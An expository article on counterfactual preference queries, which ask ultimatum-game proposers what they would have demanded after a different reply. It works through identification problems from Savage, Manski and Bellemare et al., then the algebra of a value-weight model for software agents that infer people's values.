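# Counterfactual Preference Queries: Learning a Person's Values by Asking What They Would Have Proposed After a Different Reply

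## The ultimatum game and the question about a different reply

A counterfactual preference query is a question put to a bargainer about what they would have proposed if the other side had replied differently. Its purpose is to find out what the bargainer cares about, which their actual proposals often leave unclear. Researchers devised the query for the ultimatum game, an experiment in which two people divide a sum of money under simple rules.

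Suppose two players are dividing 1,000. The proposer demands 600, which leaves an offer of 400 for the responder. The responder can accept this split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. They can't negotiate. Here the responder rejects it, and in the next round the proposer faces a different responder and demands 500. The query to her would be: "The responder rejected your demand of 600. What would you have demanded next if the responder had accepted it?" She might answer 500, which is what she actually demanded, or she might answer 650. If the responder had accepted the 600, the query would be about what she would have demanded after a rejection.

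People do not play the ultimatum game as if they cared only about money. If they did, responders would accept any positive offer, and proposers who counted on that would demand nearly everything. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first experiment with the game in 1982, and many others have followed. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, pooled 5,950 demands and replies from five such studies, rescaled here to a sum of 1,000. In the first round, proposers demanded 562 on average and responders accepted 81 percent of the time. In other experiments, responders have turned down as much as 40 percent of the sum. Players in the pooled studies kept their roles but met a different, anonymous opponent each round, so a proposer could not build a reputation but could learn something about responders in general from a rejection.

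The dictator game removes the responder's right to refuse, so one player divides the sum and the other gets whatever is left. Most dictators still give something away. An ultimatum proposer who offers 400 may do so out of the same generosity, because they expect the responder to refuse a smaller offer, or for both reasons. The dictator game removes the second reason, but it also removes the reply that a counterfactual preference query would change.

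### Values, norms and two kinds of evidence

Mercuur and colleagues explain play in the ultimatum game through values, meaning what a person finds important in life. They single out wealth, which in this game means wanting more money, and fairness, which means wanting an equal split. They describe this choice as an educated guess about what matters in the game. They also draw on survey work by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who found that people who rate wealth highly tend to rate fairness lower. Hardly anyone rejects either value outright, so the useful thing to measure is how much weight a person gives each relative to the other. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) call these relative weights a person's value preferences.

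A norm here is what a person believes others do or expect. The belief can guide behaviour even if it is wrong. For example, "Proposers should demand 60 percent of the sum" is a norm for any proposer who believes that other people think so. The proposer never sees what other proposers demand, so she can only learn from the replies. If a responder rejects 600, she has some reason to think that people expect a lower demand, while an acceptance gives her some reason to think that 600 is normal, or even modest.

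Mercuur and colleagues treat values as the static part of a player's behaviour and norms as the part that changes as replies come in. If a reply had been different, the proposer's picture of what others expect should change while her values stay the same. How far her demand would then move is therefore evidence of how much attention she gives the norm. This assumes that a few rounds of bargaining do not alter what she finds important, which seems reasonable for a laboratory game but less obviously so for a long and bitter negotiation.

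The demands of 600 and 500 are evidence of her observed preferences, which are inferred from choices she actually made with money at stake. Her answer to the query is evidence of a stated preference, because she only reports what she would have chosen and no payment depends on it. Some theorists would admit only the first kind of evidence, since on their view there is no gap between what an agent chooses and what the agent prefers. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out the objection that such a theory cannot restrict choice in novel situations and cannot explain what causes the agent to choose as they do. Both problems arise with the proposer. Her record contains no demand made after an acceptance of 600, and it does not show whether she lowered her demand to 500 out of fairness or because she had changed her mind about what responders would accept.

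### Where the query comes from

In *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur, Dignum, van den Hoven and Jonker (2020) proposed the query as a tool for autonomous agents, software that acts with some independence among people or on their behalf. Such an agent needs to estimate what people care about, but it can't always do so by watching them, because different mixtures of values and norms can produce the same behaviour. An employee may work long hours because colleagues do, although this conflicts with the employee's own values. Software that inferred those values from the timesheets would get them wrong and might then act on the mistake. The agent uses the query when it has watched a proposer for some rounds and several explanations still fit equally well. It picks a past round, asks what the proposer would demand if the reply in that round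 had been the opposite one, and keeps the explanations that fit the answer. The researchers put the question only to simulated proposers, and they say a real person might find it very demanding.

The query is one small tool for what Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues call value inference, the larger task of identifying people's values and working out how people rank them. Most current methods rely on either observing people or asking them questions. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine learning methods, infers the goals that would make a person's observed behaviour sensible. In Schwartz's surveys, people report directly what matters to them. The query is also a question, but people answer it by making a choice in a described situation. The idea of learning about people this way is much older than the software.

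### Savage's three modes of interrogation

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Savage (1972) considers whether to watch people or ask them in order to find out which of two events they consider more probable. He thinks little of asking, which he calls direct interrogation. Many people doubt that "more probable to me than" has a clear meaning without further analysis. Even if it had one, he does not see what the answer would tell anyone about how the person behaves under uncertainty. A state of mind that never shows itself outside talk is irrelevant to his theory, and one that does can, at least in principle, be tested through behaviour.

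So Savage prefers, in principle, what he calls behavioural interrogation. In his example, a man has taken two eggs from his icebox, one brown and one white, and is about to open them. Someone offers him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. Whatever happens, he will get two guaranteed eggs in exchange for his own, so he has no reason to care about the eggs apart from the bet. If he picks the brown egg, Savage is content to say that the man thinks it more likely to be good, even though the man has not stated an opinion.

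Between these Savage places an intermediate mode, in which one leaves feelings aside and asks what the person would do in a described situation. The counterfactual preference query is of this kind, but it asks about a past situation that in fact turned out differently. Savage accepts the intermediate mode as "a compromise between economy and rigor" if the theory of decision is an empirical theory about how people in fact choose. If the theory is instead normative, a set of standards of consistency that people apply to their own decisions, this mode seems to him just the right one.

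Asking people what they would choose is more economical than running experiments with real choices. Such experiments take time, money and effort, particularly when the consequences are expensive to provide, and they raise moral and even legal questions about the treatment of subjects. Savage mentions an experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee made sure that every subject would come out ahead financially, without telling the subjects.

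He also describes a difficulty that no budget would remove. A hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a glass of beer. If an investigator offers him all three in good faith, he takes the swim, and the investigator can no longer observe his preference between the shower and the beer. Because he already has the swim, a further offer would have him choose between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer, which is a different choice. The same difficulty arises with the proposer. After her 600 is rejected, she makes one demand, and no one can observe the demand she would have made after an acceptance. Investigators could wait for a similar occasion, as Savage suggests they sometimes do, and an acceptance may well come later in the game. But by then she will have seen other replies as well, so the occasion will not be quite the same.

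Savage reports a way around the problem that he learned from W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three options, knowing that the experimenter will draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. Any comparison in the ranking might determine what he gets, so he has a reason to rank honestly. Experimental economists use a related procedure, the strategy method, in which players commit in advance to a choice for every move the other player might make. But once the proposer knows that the responder has rejected the 600, an investigator can no longer collect a binding choice for the case of acceptance and has to ask what the proposer would have chosen.

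Savage gives the query less support than a quick reading of him would suggest. His warmer endorsement concerns the normative use, in which people check their own preferences for consistency. *The Noble Savage* (2010), on the blog The Big Questions, quotes his example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference feels trifling. The man then reflects that if he already had the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realizes that he has made a mistake. Imagining the other situation changes his mind. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues instead want to know what values lie behind demands that the proposer has already made. That is an empirical question, so Savage's argument from economy and rigor is the one that applies. The radio example also suggests a risk. A proposer who stops to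 think about what she would have demanded may likewise come to a view that she did not hold when she was playing.

### Two questions that resemble it

The query is easy to confuse with a question about a future choice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare it with one such question, "What would your next demand be?" To answer that, the proposer takes the game as it stands, with the 600 rejected, and names a figure. The agent, as responder, accepts or rejects that figure and asks again, so each round adds a new reply. With the counterfactual preference query, the agent instead asks the proposer to suppose that an earlier reply was different. The agent can then ask about a state of the game that may be many rounds away from the actual one, or that play might never reach.

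Nobody can check the answer to this question, however. If the proposer says that she will demand 500 next, one can play the next round and see. A conditional forecast, such as what she would do if the next responder rejected her proposal, can be tested whenever a responder does reject one. But the responder did not accept the 600, and no later round can change that. Her behavior after other acceptances may make her answer more or less believable, but it cannot show what she would have done if this responder had accepted.

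The investigator could instead ask her why she came down to 500. Mercuur and colleagues point out that people explain what they do by appeal to values and norms, so she will probably have an answer, and it may well be true. But if she says, "I wanted to be fair," she may mean that she cares about an equal split whatever others think, or that people generally regard 500 as fair and she did not want to be out of line. The investigator would have to ask her which she meant and rely on her own account of her motives, which is close to what Savage called direct interrogation. The answer to the counterfactual preference query is a number. She has to know that she would have demanded 650, but she does not have to know why or have any opinion about her values, because the investigator can compare the 650 with the figure that each explanation predicts.

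## Why offers alone do not show what a proposer values

Suppose two proposers are each dividing 1,000 with a responder, demands go up in steps of 100, and both proposers demand 500. One of them cares only about her own money. She is certain the responder would accept an even split, thinks a demand of 600 has a 0.7 chance of being accepted, and thinks the responder would reject anything higher. Demanding 600 would earn her 0.7 × 600 = 420 on average, which is less than 500, so she demands 500.

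The other proposer is fair-minded and dislikes getting more than the responder. Her utility, a number for how good she considers an outcome, is her own money minus 0.6 times her lead over the responder. An even split gives her a utility of 500. If she gets 600 and the responder gets 400, her lead of 200 reduces her utility by 120, to 480. She therefore demands 500 even if she is sure that the responder would accept a demand for 600.

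An observer who sees only that two proposers each demanded 500 cannot tell which one fears a refusal and which one wants to be fair. But if both became certain that the responder would accept 600, the selfish proposer would move to 600 and the fair-minded one would stay at 500.

More rounds of the same game may not help. When the selfish proposer demands 500 and the responder accepts, the proposer doesn't learn whether the responder would have accepted a demand for 600, so her belief and her demand stay the same. Econometricians call this an identification problem, meaning that no amount of the same kind of data could single out one explanation. A larger sample makes estimates more precise, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same data. To do that, the observer needs either a different kind of data or an assumption.

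The problem is worst when a proposer offers an even split. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to a demand of 600 being accepted, and let *a* be how much she dislikes each unit of her lead. She prefers 500 to 600 whenever *p*(600 − 200*a*) is less than 500. If *a* is 0, this holds for any *p* below 0.83. If *a* is 0.2, it holds for any *p* below 0.89, and if *a* is above 0.5, it holds whatever she believes. A demand of 500 is therefore compatible with pure selfishness, a strong concern for fairness, and any mixture of the two. A demand of 600 would be more informative, because no proposer with *a* above 0.5 would make it.

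### Manski's six proposers

Charles Manski raised this problem for experimental economics in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (2002). Proposers in ultimatum games often offer an even split, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that a preference for fairness is common. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) restates the argument with six imaginary types of proposer, all of whom maximize their expected utility. Three types want only their own money. The other three want to maximize the product of the two players' payoffs, which is a strong form of fairness because they care equally about both payoffs. Within each group, each type has a different belief about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. When the sum to be divided is 1,000, the six types make these demands:

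| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Demand if she wants only her own money | Demand if she cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.5 to 1 as the offer goes from 0 to 500 | 750 | 500 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from 0 to 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from 0 to 1,000 | 500 | 333 |

Four of the six types demand 500, and two of those four are selfish. In the middle row, Manski sets the chance that a responder accepts an offer of *c* at *c*/(1,000 − *c*). The selfish proposer keeps 1,000 − *c* if the responder accepts, so her expected money is exactly *c*. It rises with her offer until 500, where acceptance is certain and offering more only loses her money. In the bottom row, the chance of acceptance is *c*/1,000, so 500 is still her best offer even though she expects it to be rejected half the time. A demand of 500 therefore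 doesn't show whether a proposer is selfish or how likely she thinks the responder is to accept.

Manski makes the same argument about education. Economists who study why young people go to college have to make assumptions about what students expect to earn. If students ignore their own ability when forming these expectations, but economists assume they consider it, the economists may conclude that students do not care about the returns to schooling.

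Researchers usually deal with this problem by assuming rational expectations, which in the ultimatum game means that proposers know the true acceptance rates. The experimenter can then calculate *p* from the responders' replies, and only *a* remains unknown. Manski finds the assumption implausible in most settings because people, like economists, have to infer how others behave from limited data. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* adds that the assumption is particularly odd when an experiment is meant to find out what types of people there are, because it implies that the players already know the answer.

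The method in that paper does not assume rational expectations, and in general it gives only bounds on how common each type is. In the example with steps of 100, suppose that 80 percent of proposers demand 500 and 20 percent demand 600. The share with *a* above 0.5 could then be anything from zero to 80 percent. This range is wide, but it rules out the possibility that everyone is strongly fair-minded.

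### Removing the fear of refusal

Experimenters can also use the dictator game, where beliefs about refusal no longer matter. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) compared it with the ultimatum game, using sums of $5 and $10. When they paid the players, the outcomes of the two games differed significantly, and doubling the sum did not change this. Dictators gave less on average than ultimatum proposers offered. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone cannot explain the offers. Since most dictators give something, fear of refusal probably can't explain all the offers either.

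If offers fall when responders lose the right to refuse, fear of refusal must have raised some of the ultimatum offers, but the comparison does not show which proposers were afraid. The inference also depends on people caring about fairness to the same degree in both games. A proposer might feel more protective of someone who cannot refuse, or freer to take the money.

### Asking proposers what they expect

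Manski's remedy is to ask people for their expectations as probabilities. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, did this in March 2004 with members of the CentERpanel, a Dutch internet survey of about 2,000 households. They analyzed 377 proposers and 335 responders in an ultimatum game, along with 260 people who divided the same sum as dictators. The sum was 1,000 points, worth 10 euros. Proposers could offer 0, 150, 300, 450, 550, 700, 850 or all 1,000. The researchers left out the even split so that every proposer had to keep more or less than half.

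Responders stated in advance which of the eight offers they would accept. After the proposers had chosen, the researchers asked roughly half of them how many people out of 100 would accept each offer, and asked the rest how many would reject it. The question came too late to influence the offers, but a proposer might still have reported beliefs that made her offer look sensible. The researchers did not pay for accuracy, and they cite earlier studies in which such payments made no significant difference to what people reported.

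Proposers' stated beliefs were far from the actual acceptance rates. Among responders, 93 percent accepted 450, but only 32 percent accepted 300. The model estimates that its baseline group of proposers believed these rates were about 54 and 42 percent, with no significant differences in beliefs between social groups. So proposers underestimated the chance that a nearly even offer would be accepted and overestimated the chance for a low one. Only 55 percent of responders accepted all 1,000, and proposers did anticipate that many would turn down very generous offers.

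Bellemare and colleagues then estimated how much people dislike being ahead and how much they dislike being behind, once with the stated beliefs and once on the assumption that proposers knew the true acceptance rates. In *Supplement to "Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population Using Experimental Decisions"* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008), proposers' average coefficient on being ahead, which corresponds to *a*, is 1.314 with stated beliefs and 3.117 with true acceptance rates. The two coefficients are not fully comparable, because the model also lets the dislike grow faster or slower as the lead increases. With true rates, it tapers off at large leads.

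A rough calculation shows how beliefs could make such a difference. About 53 percent of proposers offered 550 and kept only 450. Responders accepted offers of 450 and 550 about equally often, so a proposer who knew this would have been giving up 100 points for almost no extra safety. Ignoring any dislike of being behind, she would need an *a* of about 1.1 to do that. Under the stated beliefs, an offer of 550 is somewhat safer than one of 450, so an *a* of about 0.6 is enough. The effect is reversed for low offers. A selfish proposer who knew the true acceptance rates would expect 512 points from offering 450 and only 224 from offering 300, so fear of rejection alone would keep her from making the lower offer. Under the stated beliefs, she would expect about 299 and 293, so fear can hardly explain why only 4 percent of proposers offered 300, and the model has to attribute the rarity of that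 offer to fairness.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the model on the dictators, whose choices they had not used to estimate it. To predict those choices, they kept the proposers' estimated preferences and set the probability of acceptance to one, the same change that distinguishes the two proposers in the opening example. The table shows the actual and predicted percentages of dictators who chose each of the four most common offers.

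| Offer | Actual dictators | Predicted, using stated beliefs | Predicted, using true acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 67.1 |
| 300 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| 450 | 51.1 | 44.2 | 2.0 |
| 550 | 25.0 | 31.1 | 28.5 |

With true acceptance rates, the model predicts that two thirds of dictators would give nothing, but only 7 percent did. With stated beliefs, its predictions are close, though it puts too few dictators at 450 and too many at 550. Both versions had fitted the whole sample's ultimatum offers quite well, and their fits differed most clearly among proposers under 35. A good fit to the offers therefore did little to show whether a model described proposers' motives correctly.

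The researchers also used the model to simulate ultimatum offers by men without jobs. It predicts that every group will offer close to an even split, but for different reasons. Young, highly educated men do so mostly because they expect responders to reject lower offers. Older men with little schooling do so because they dislike inequality. These predictions apply to groups, not individuals, and the sample included only 66 ultimatum proposers under 35.

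Some ambiguities remain even when proposers' beliefs are measured. Proposers gave lower chances of acceptance when asked about accepting than when asked about rejecting. The model assumes that they acted on a belief halfway between the two, which their choices cannot confirm. Bellemare and colleagues also say that their design cannot separate a dislike of inequality from a concern for efficiency, which would make people reluctant to waste the money by rejecting an offer. They add that other theories of fairness might fit the data equally well.

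An experiment cited by Bellemare and colleagues also supports using stated beliefs. In repeated two-player games run by Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter, players acted more in line with the beliefs they stated than with beliefs an analyst had inferred from past decisions. This is a reason for caution about Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' model of the proposer, which calculates the norm from past replies instead of using her own account of what it is.

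### Observing the same person in different situations

The other kind of new data comes from watching one person play several versions of the game. Suppose an investigator tells a proposer the true chance, *p*, that responders will accept 600, and varies *p* from game to game by drawing responders from different groups. If proposers believe the investigator, a selfish one will switch from 500 to 600 once *p* passes 0.83, and one with an *a* of 0.2 will switch at 0.89. A single game gave the observer one inequality with two unknowns, but because the investigator now supplies *p*, the switching point reveals *a*.

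This works only for values of *a* up to 0.5. A proposer with an *a* of 0.6 and one with an *a* of 2 will both demand 500 in every version. To separate them, the investigator has to make equality expensive, for example by offering a choice between two guaranteed outcomes: 600 for her and 400 for the other player, or 450 each. The proposer with an *a* of 0.6 takes the unequal split, which is worth 480 to her, while the one with an *a* of 2 takes the 450. The choice of situations therefore matters, because even a long series of badly chosen games could fail to narrow down *a*.

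Castillo, Cross and Freer pursue this idea in a family of simple bargaining games. They start from Manski's point that different combinations of decision rules and beliefs can explain the same choices. They vary the sum at stake and the cost of giving to test preferences under minimal restrictions. They find little support for convexity, the common assumption that someone who likes two outcomes equally will like a mixture of them at least as much. The formula with *a* assumes convexity, so it may be wrong for some people.

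### When people make mistakes

So far the proposers have all chosen well, given their aims and beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior, also has to allow for mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common way to do this, Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the best option.

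An observer can't infer the two proposers' motives from their mistakes without knowing how careful each one is. People make a mistake more often when they lose less by it. The selfish proposer loses 80 on average if she demands 600 instead of 500, and the fair-minded one loses only 20. But if β is 0.01 for the selfish proposer and 0.04 for the fair-minded one, β times the loss is 0.8 for both. When 500 and 600 are the only options, each of them then demands 500 about 69 percent of the time.

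People's mistakes are also partly systematic, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. For instance, the wording of a problem can change what people choose. A program could try to learn these biases along with the preferences, but it would need some limit on what the biases can be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that even favoring simpler models of human decision-making does not solve this, because it cannot rule out, for example, that people are anti-rational and act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

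One explanation of the fair-minded proposer's demand is that she likes money, dislikes being ahead, and chooses the option she likes most. Another is that she hates money, loves being ahead, and always chooses the option she likes least. Reversing both her preferences and the way she chooses leaves every choice unchanged. The two explanations therefore predict the same demand in every version of the game, so neither a new version nor a counterfactual preference query can distinguish them.

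People already know enough about each other not to believe that proposers are anti-rational, but an observer who has only the demands must add that knowledge as an assumption. More plausibly, a proposer may halve any sum out of habit, without thinking about fairness or refusal. She would still demand 500 if she were sure that the responder would accept a demand for 600, and the observer would wrongly count her as fair-minded.

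### Language models that read the bargaining

Recent software also uses what negotiators say, to try to overcome the limits of offers. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, using a simulated dispute over a sports facility with six parties and five issues. All the negotiators were GPT-4.1 agents. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six parties.

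Each agent keeps a list of hypotheses about another party's preferences, such as how much weight that party gives to each issue. When the party makes an offer, the agent raises the probability of the hypotheses under which the offer was likely. A language model then turns the accompanying message into a simple signal, for example that the party prefers one issue to another, and the agent updates its probabilities again. If a hypothesis puts 40 percent of the total weight on an issue, the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to a statement favoring that issue under that hypothesis.

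Across 500 runs, all six parties agreed 62 percent of the time when every agent used both offers and messages, compared with 56 percent when they used offers alone. Adding messages also reduced the average squared error of the estimated preferences from 189 to 159. The messages did not help with every party, and for the mayor the estimate from offers alone was better.

The method relies on assumptions to separate preferences from strategy, as rational expectations do in the ultimatum game. Konishi and colleagues assume that each party starts with high demands and concedes over time along a known path. This fixes the strategic part of an offer in advance, so the agent can attribute the rest to preferences. If a party holds out because it expects the others to give in, the agent may conclude that the party cares a great deal about the issue. They also assume that messages are broadly truthful,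 and that a party's offer and message are independent once its preferences are known. A negotiator who bluffs in both would violate these assumptions, and the agent would count the bluff as two separate pieces of evidence.

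## How an answer about a different reply separates two explanations

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a proposer with one formula, which their simulated proposers follow exactly, apart from rounding:

demand = *w* × *V* + (1 − *w*) × *N*

*V* is her value-based demand, the amount she would demand if she followed only her own values. *N* is the norm signal, the demand people seem to expect, judging by past replies. The value weight, *w*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much she follows her own values rather than the norm. If *V* is 500, *N* is 800 and *w* is 0.5, she demands 650, halfway between the two.

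In the earlier simulations by Mercuur and colleagues, some players always followed their values and others always followed the norm. The formula allows one person to follow both. *V* and *w* stay the same throughout the game, while *N* can change with each reply. The agent can calculate *N* because it knows which demands responders accepted and rejected, but it has to infer *V* and *w*, and a single demand gives it one equation for those two unknowns.

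### How *V* follows from wealth and fairness

Each proposer attaches some importance to wealth and some to fairness, and the two figures always add up to 2. Anyone who cares more about one therefore cares less about the other, which is a tidier version of the pattern in Schwartz's surveys. Every possible demand also gets a score between 0 and 1 on each value. The wealth score is the share of the sum that she would keep, so a demand of 600 scores 0.6. The fairness score is 1 for an even split and falls steadily to 0 as the division approaches all or nothing, so a demand of 600 scores 0.8. The formula for utility combines these figures:

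utility = −(importance of wealth)/(wealth score + 0.5) − (importance of fairness)/(fairness score + 0.5)

*V* is the demand with the highest utility. Utilities are always negative here, so the highest is the one closest to zero. For a proposer who gives wealth an importance of 1.18 and fairness 0.82, a demand of 500 has a utility of −1.727, 600 has −1.703 and 700 has −1.729, so her *V* is about 600. No proposer has a *V* below 500, because raising a lower demand to 500 improves both scores. The table gives *V* for several proposers, to the nearest 5.

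| Importance of wealth | Importance of fairness | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 or less | 1.06 or more | 500 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 525 |
| 1.18 | 0.82 | 600 |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 745 |
| 1.90 or more | 0.10 or less | 1,000 |

Real demands are spread out around their average, and of the rules Mercuur and colleagues tried, only dividing by the scores could produce a similar spread. They also tried multiplying each score by its importance and adding the results. Under that rule, a proposer demands 500 unless wealth matters more than twice as much to her as fairness, in which case she demands 1,000.

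The utility formula above differs from the one in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' 2020 paper, which leaves out a "1 −". Mercuur and colleagues define the fairness score as 1 − |500 − demand|/500. The 2020 paper has only |500 − demand|/500, which measures unfairness because it is 0 for an even split and 1 when one player takes everything. With that formula, a demand of 1,000 gets the best possible score on both values, so every proposer would demand the whole sum, however much she cared about fairness. The omission is also in the paper's final published version.

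The mistake is probably in the text but not in the simulation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report that the importance of wealth minus the importance of fairness affects a proposer's demand only when this difference is between −0.15 and 1.79. The corrected formula gives nearly the same range, −0.12 to 1.79. The printed formula gives no such range, because *V* would always be 1,000.

### How *N* follows from past replies

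The model summarizes the replies a proposer has seen as a single number, *N*, which is halfway between the highest demand a responder has accepted and the lowest demand a responder has rejected. If responders have accepted 500 and 550 and rejected 650 and 700, *N* is 600.

This rule needs at least one acceptance and one rejection. Mercuur and colleagues had proposers pick demands at random until they had both, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues added rules for when one or both are missing. If the proposer has seen only acceptances, *N* is halfway between her highest accepted demand and the full 1,000. If she has seen only rejections, *N* is halfway between her lowest rejected demand and 500. Before any reply, the model draws *N* at random from a normal distribution with the same average and spread as people's real first demands, and she does not carry that value over to later rounds.

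The number of replies does not by itself affect *N*. Ten acceptances of 600 give an *N* of 800, the same as one acceptance. Early in the game, a single reply can have a large effect. If a responder accepts her first demand of 600, *N* is 800, and if the responder rejects it, *N* is 550. Later replies may have no effect. Suppose one responder has accepted 700 and another has rejected 600, so that *N* is 650. If she then demands something between 600 and 700, neither an acceptance nor a rejection will change *N*. How much an agent can learn from a counterfactual preference query thus depends on which reply the agent asks her to imagine reversed.

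### Two proposers who both demand 650

Suppose a proposer demands 600 in the first round and the responder accepts, so *N* is 800. The proposer then demands 650 in the next round. She could be person A, with a *V* of 500 and a *w* of 0.5. A would like an even split but goes halfway toward what she thinks is normal, so she demands 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 800, which is 650. She could also be person B, with a *V* of 600 and a *w* of 0.75. B wants more for herself and pays less attention to the norm, so she demands 0.75 × 600 + 0.25 × 800, which is also 650.

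If the agent will bargain for her, it matters whether she is A or B. Among people who expect an even split (*N* = 500), A would demand 500 and B would demand 575. An agent that mistook A for B would demand 75 more than she wanted.

The agent asks what she would have demanded if the responder had rejected the 600. *N* would then have been 550. A would have demanded 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 550 = 525, while B would have demanded 0.75 × 600 + 0.25 × 550 = 587.5, or 588 in whole numbers. B's demand falls less because she gives the norm less weight.

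The demand of 650 fits other explanations besides A and B. Any *w* from 0.5 to 1 works if *V* is 800 − 150/*w*. A *w* below 0.5 would require *V* to be less than 500, which the model rules out. Each combination leads to a different answer, as these four cases show.

| *w* | *V* | Actual demand | Demand if the responder had rejected 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (person A) | 500 | 650 | 525 |
| 0.60 | 550 | 650 | 550 |
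| 0.75 (person B) | 600 | 650 | 588 |
| 1.00 | 650 | 650 | 650 |

The agent can also solve for *w* and *V* directly. Call the actual demand *d*₁ and the norm signal behind it *N*₁, and call the demand in her answer *d*₂ and the norm signal that would have gone with it *N*₂. The formula then gives two equations:

*d*₁ = *wV* + (1 − *w*)*N*₁

*d*₂ = *wV* + (1 − *w*)*N*₂

The term *wV* is the same in both, so it disappears when the agent subtracts the second equation from the first. That leaves *d*₁ − *d*₂ = (1 − *w*)(*N*₁ − *N*₂), and therefore:

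1 − *w* = (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/(*N*₁ − *N*₂)

In other words, the weight she gives the norm is the change in her demand as a fraction of the change in the norm signal. With *w* known, the first equation gives *V*:

*V* = (*d*₁ − (1 − *w*)*N*₁)/*w*

If she answers 525, her demand changes by 125 while *N* changes by 250, so 1 − *w* is 0.5 and *V* is (650 − 400)/0.5 = 500. If she answers 587.5, her demand changes by 62.5, so 1 − *w* is 0.25 and *V* is (650 − 200)/0.75 = 600. An inaccurate answer would give the agent a wrong *w*, and therefore a wrong *V*.

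The agent could also get a second equation from another actual round with a different *N*, but how useful it was would depend on the reply. If the next responder accepted the 650, *N* would rise only to 825, and A and B would then demand 663 and 656, which are hard to tell apart. If the responder rejected it, *N* would fall to 625, and they would demand 563 and 606. With the query, the agent doesn't have to wait for a rejection, and A and B give answers that are further apart, at 525 and 588.

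### What no changed reply can show

If *w* is 0, the proposer always demands *N*, and *V* drops out of the formula. She demands 800 after an acceptance of 600 and would have demanded 550 after a rejection. From those two figures the agent can tell that she follows the norm completely, but not whether she privately wants an even split or the whole sum. Solving for *V* would mean dividing by zero. The problem is nearly as bad when *w* is small, because at a *w* of 0.02, proposers with a *V* of 500 and a *V* of 1,000 make demands only 10 apart.

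Better questions cannot solve this, because every question of this kind works by changing *N*. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also let the agent choose any *N* from 0 to 1,000, for up to 20 interactions. On average, it reached a single solution in 97 percent of cases. They do not explain the other 3 percent, but these were probably proposers with a *w* at or near 0.

At the other extreme, if *w* is 1, the proposer demands 650 whatever the responder did. The difference between her two demands is zero, so 1 − *w* is zero and *V* is 650. An answer that repeats the actual demand therefore still determines both *w* and *V*, as long as the reversed reply would have changed *N*.

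Even when the agent knows *V* exactly, it may not know how much she cares about fairness. Everyone who gives wealth an importance of 0.94 or less has a *V* of 500. One such proposer may care only slightly more about fairness than about money, and another may hardly care about money at all, but if they have the same *w*, they make the same demand at every *N*. For a similar reason, the proposers in the earlier example whose dislike of being ahead, *a*, was above 0.5 were indistinguishable. An investigator could separate them only by making an even split expensive, and a counterfactual preference query doesn't change that price because it changes only a reply.

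This group may be large. Mercuur and colleagues found that their value-based players came closest to people's first-round behaviour when the importance of wealth minus that of fairness averaged −0.55, with a standard deviation of 1.14. If the differences are normally distributed with those figures, about 65 percent of proposers have a *V* of 500. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report different settings, with an average difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. But they also give *w*, which cannot be negative, an average of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14. The two pairs of figures were probably swapped, in which case about two thirds of their simulated proposers also have a *V* of 500. Because their agent does not consider differences below −0.15, it gives all of these proposers the same balance of wealth and fairness and can still count the result as a single solution.

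### When a reply changes more than *N*

The subtraction works only if *V* and *w* are the same in both equations. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list the stability of values among the limitations of their work. The derivation also requires the agent's rule for *N* to match what the proposer learns from a reply.

Anger could break the first condition. Suppose A imagines the responder rejecting her 600, finds this insulting, and feels that she is now owed more. In this mood her *V* is 625 instead of 500. Her *w* is still 0.5 and *N* is 550, so she answers 0.5 × 625 + 0.5 × 550 = 587.5, which is also B's answer. The agent concludes that she has a *V* of 600 and a *w* of 0.75. These values are wrong both for when she calmly demanded 650 and for when she angrily answered the question.

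Some indirect evidence suggests that feelings affect offers. In an experiment described in *Does interoceptive awareness affect the ability to regulate unfair treatment by others?*, people first responded to offers and then made their own. Their offers differed significantly depending on whether they had reappraised the situation, that is, tried to think about it differently to manage their feelings. But these people were reacting to offers they had received, and a proposer whose offer was rejected may feel something else.

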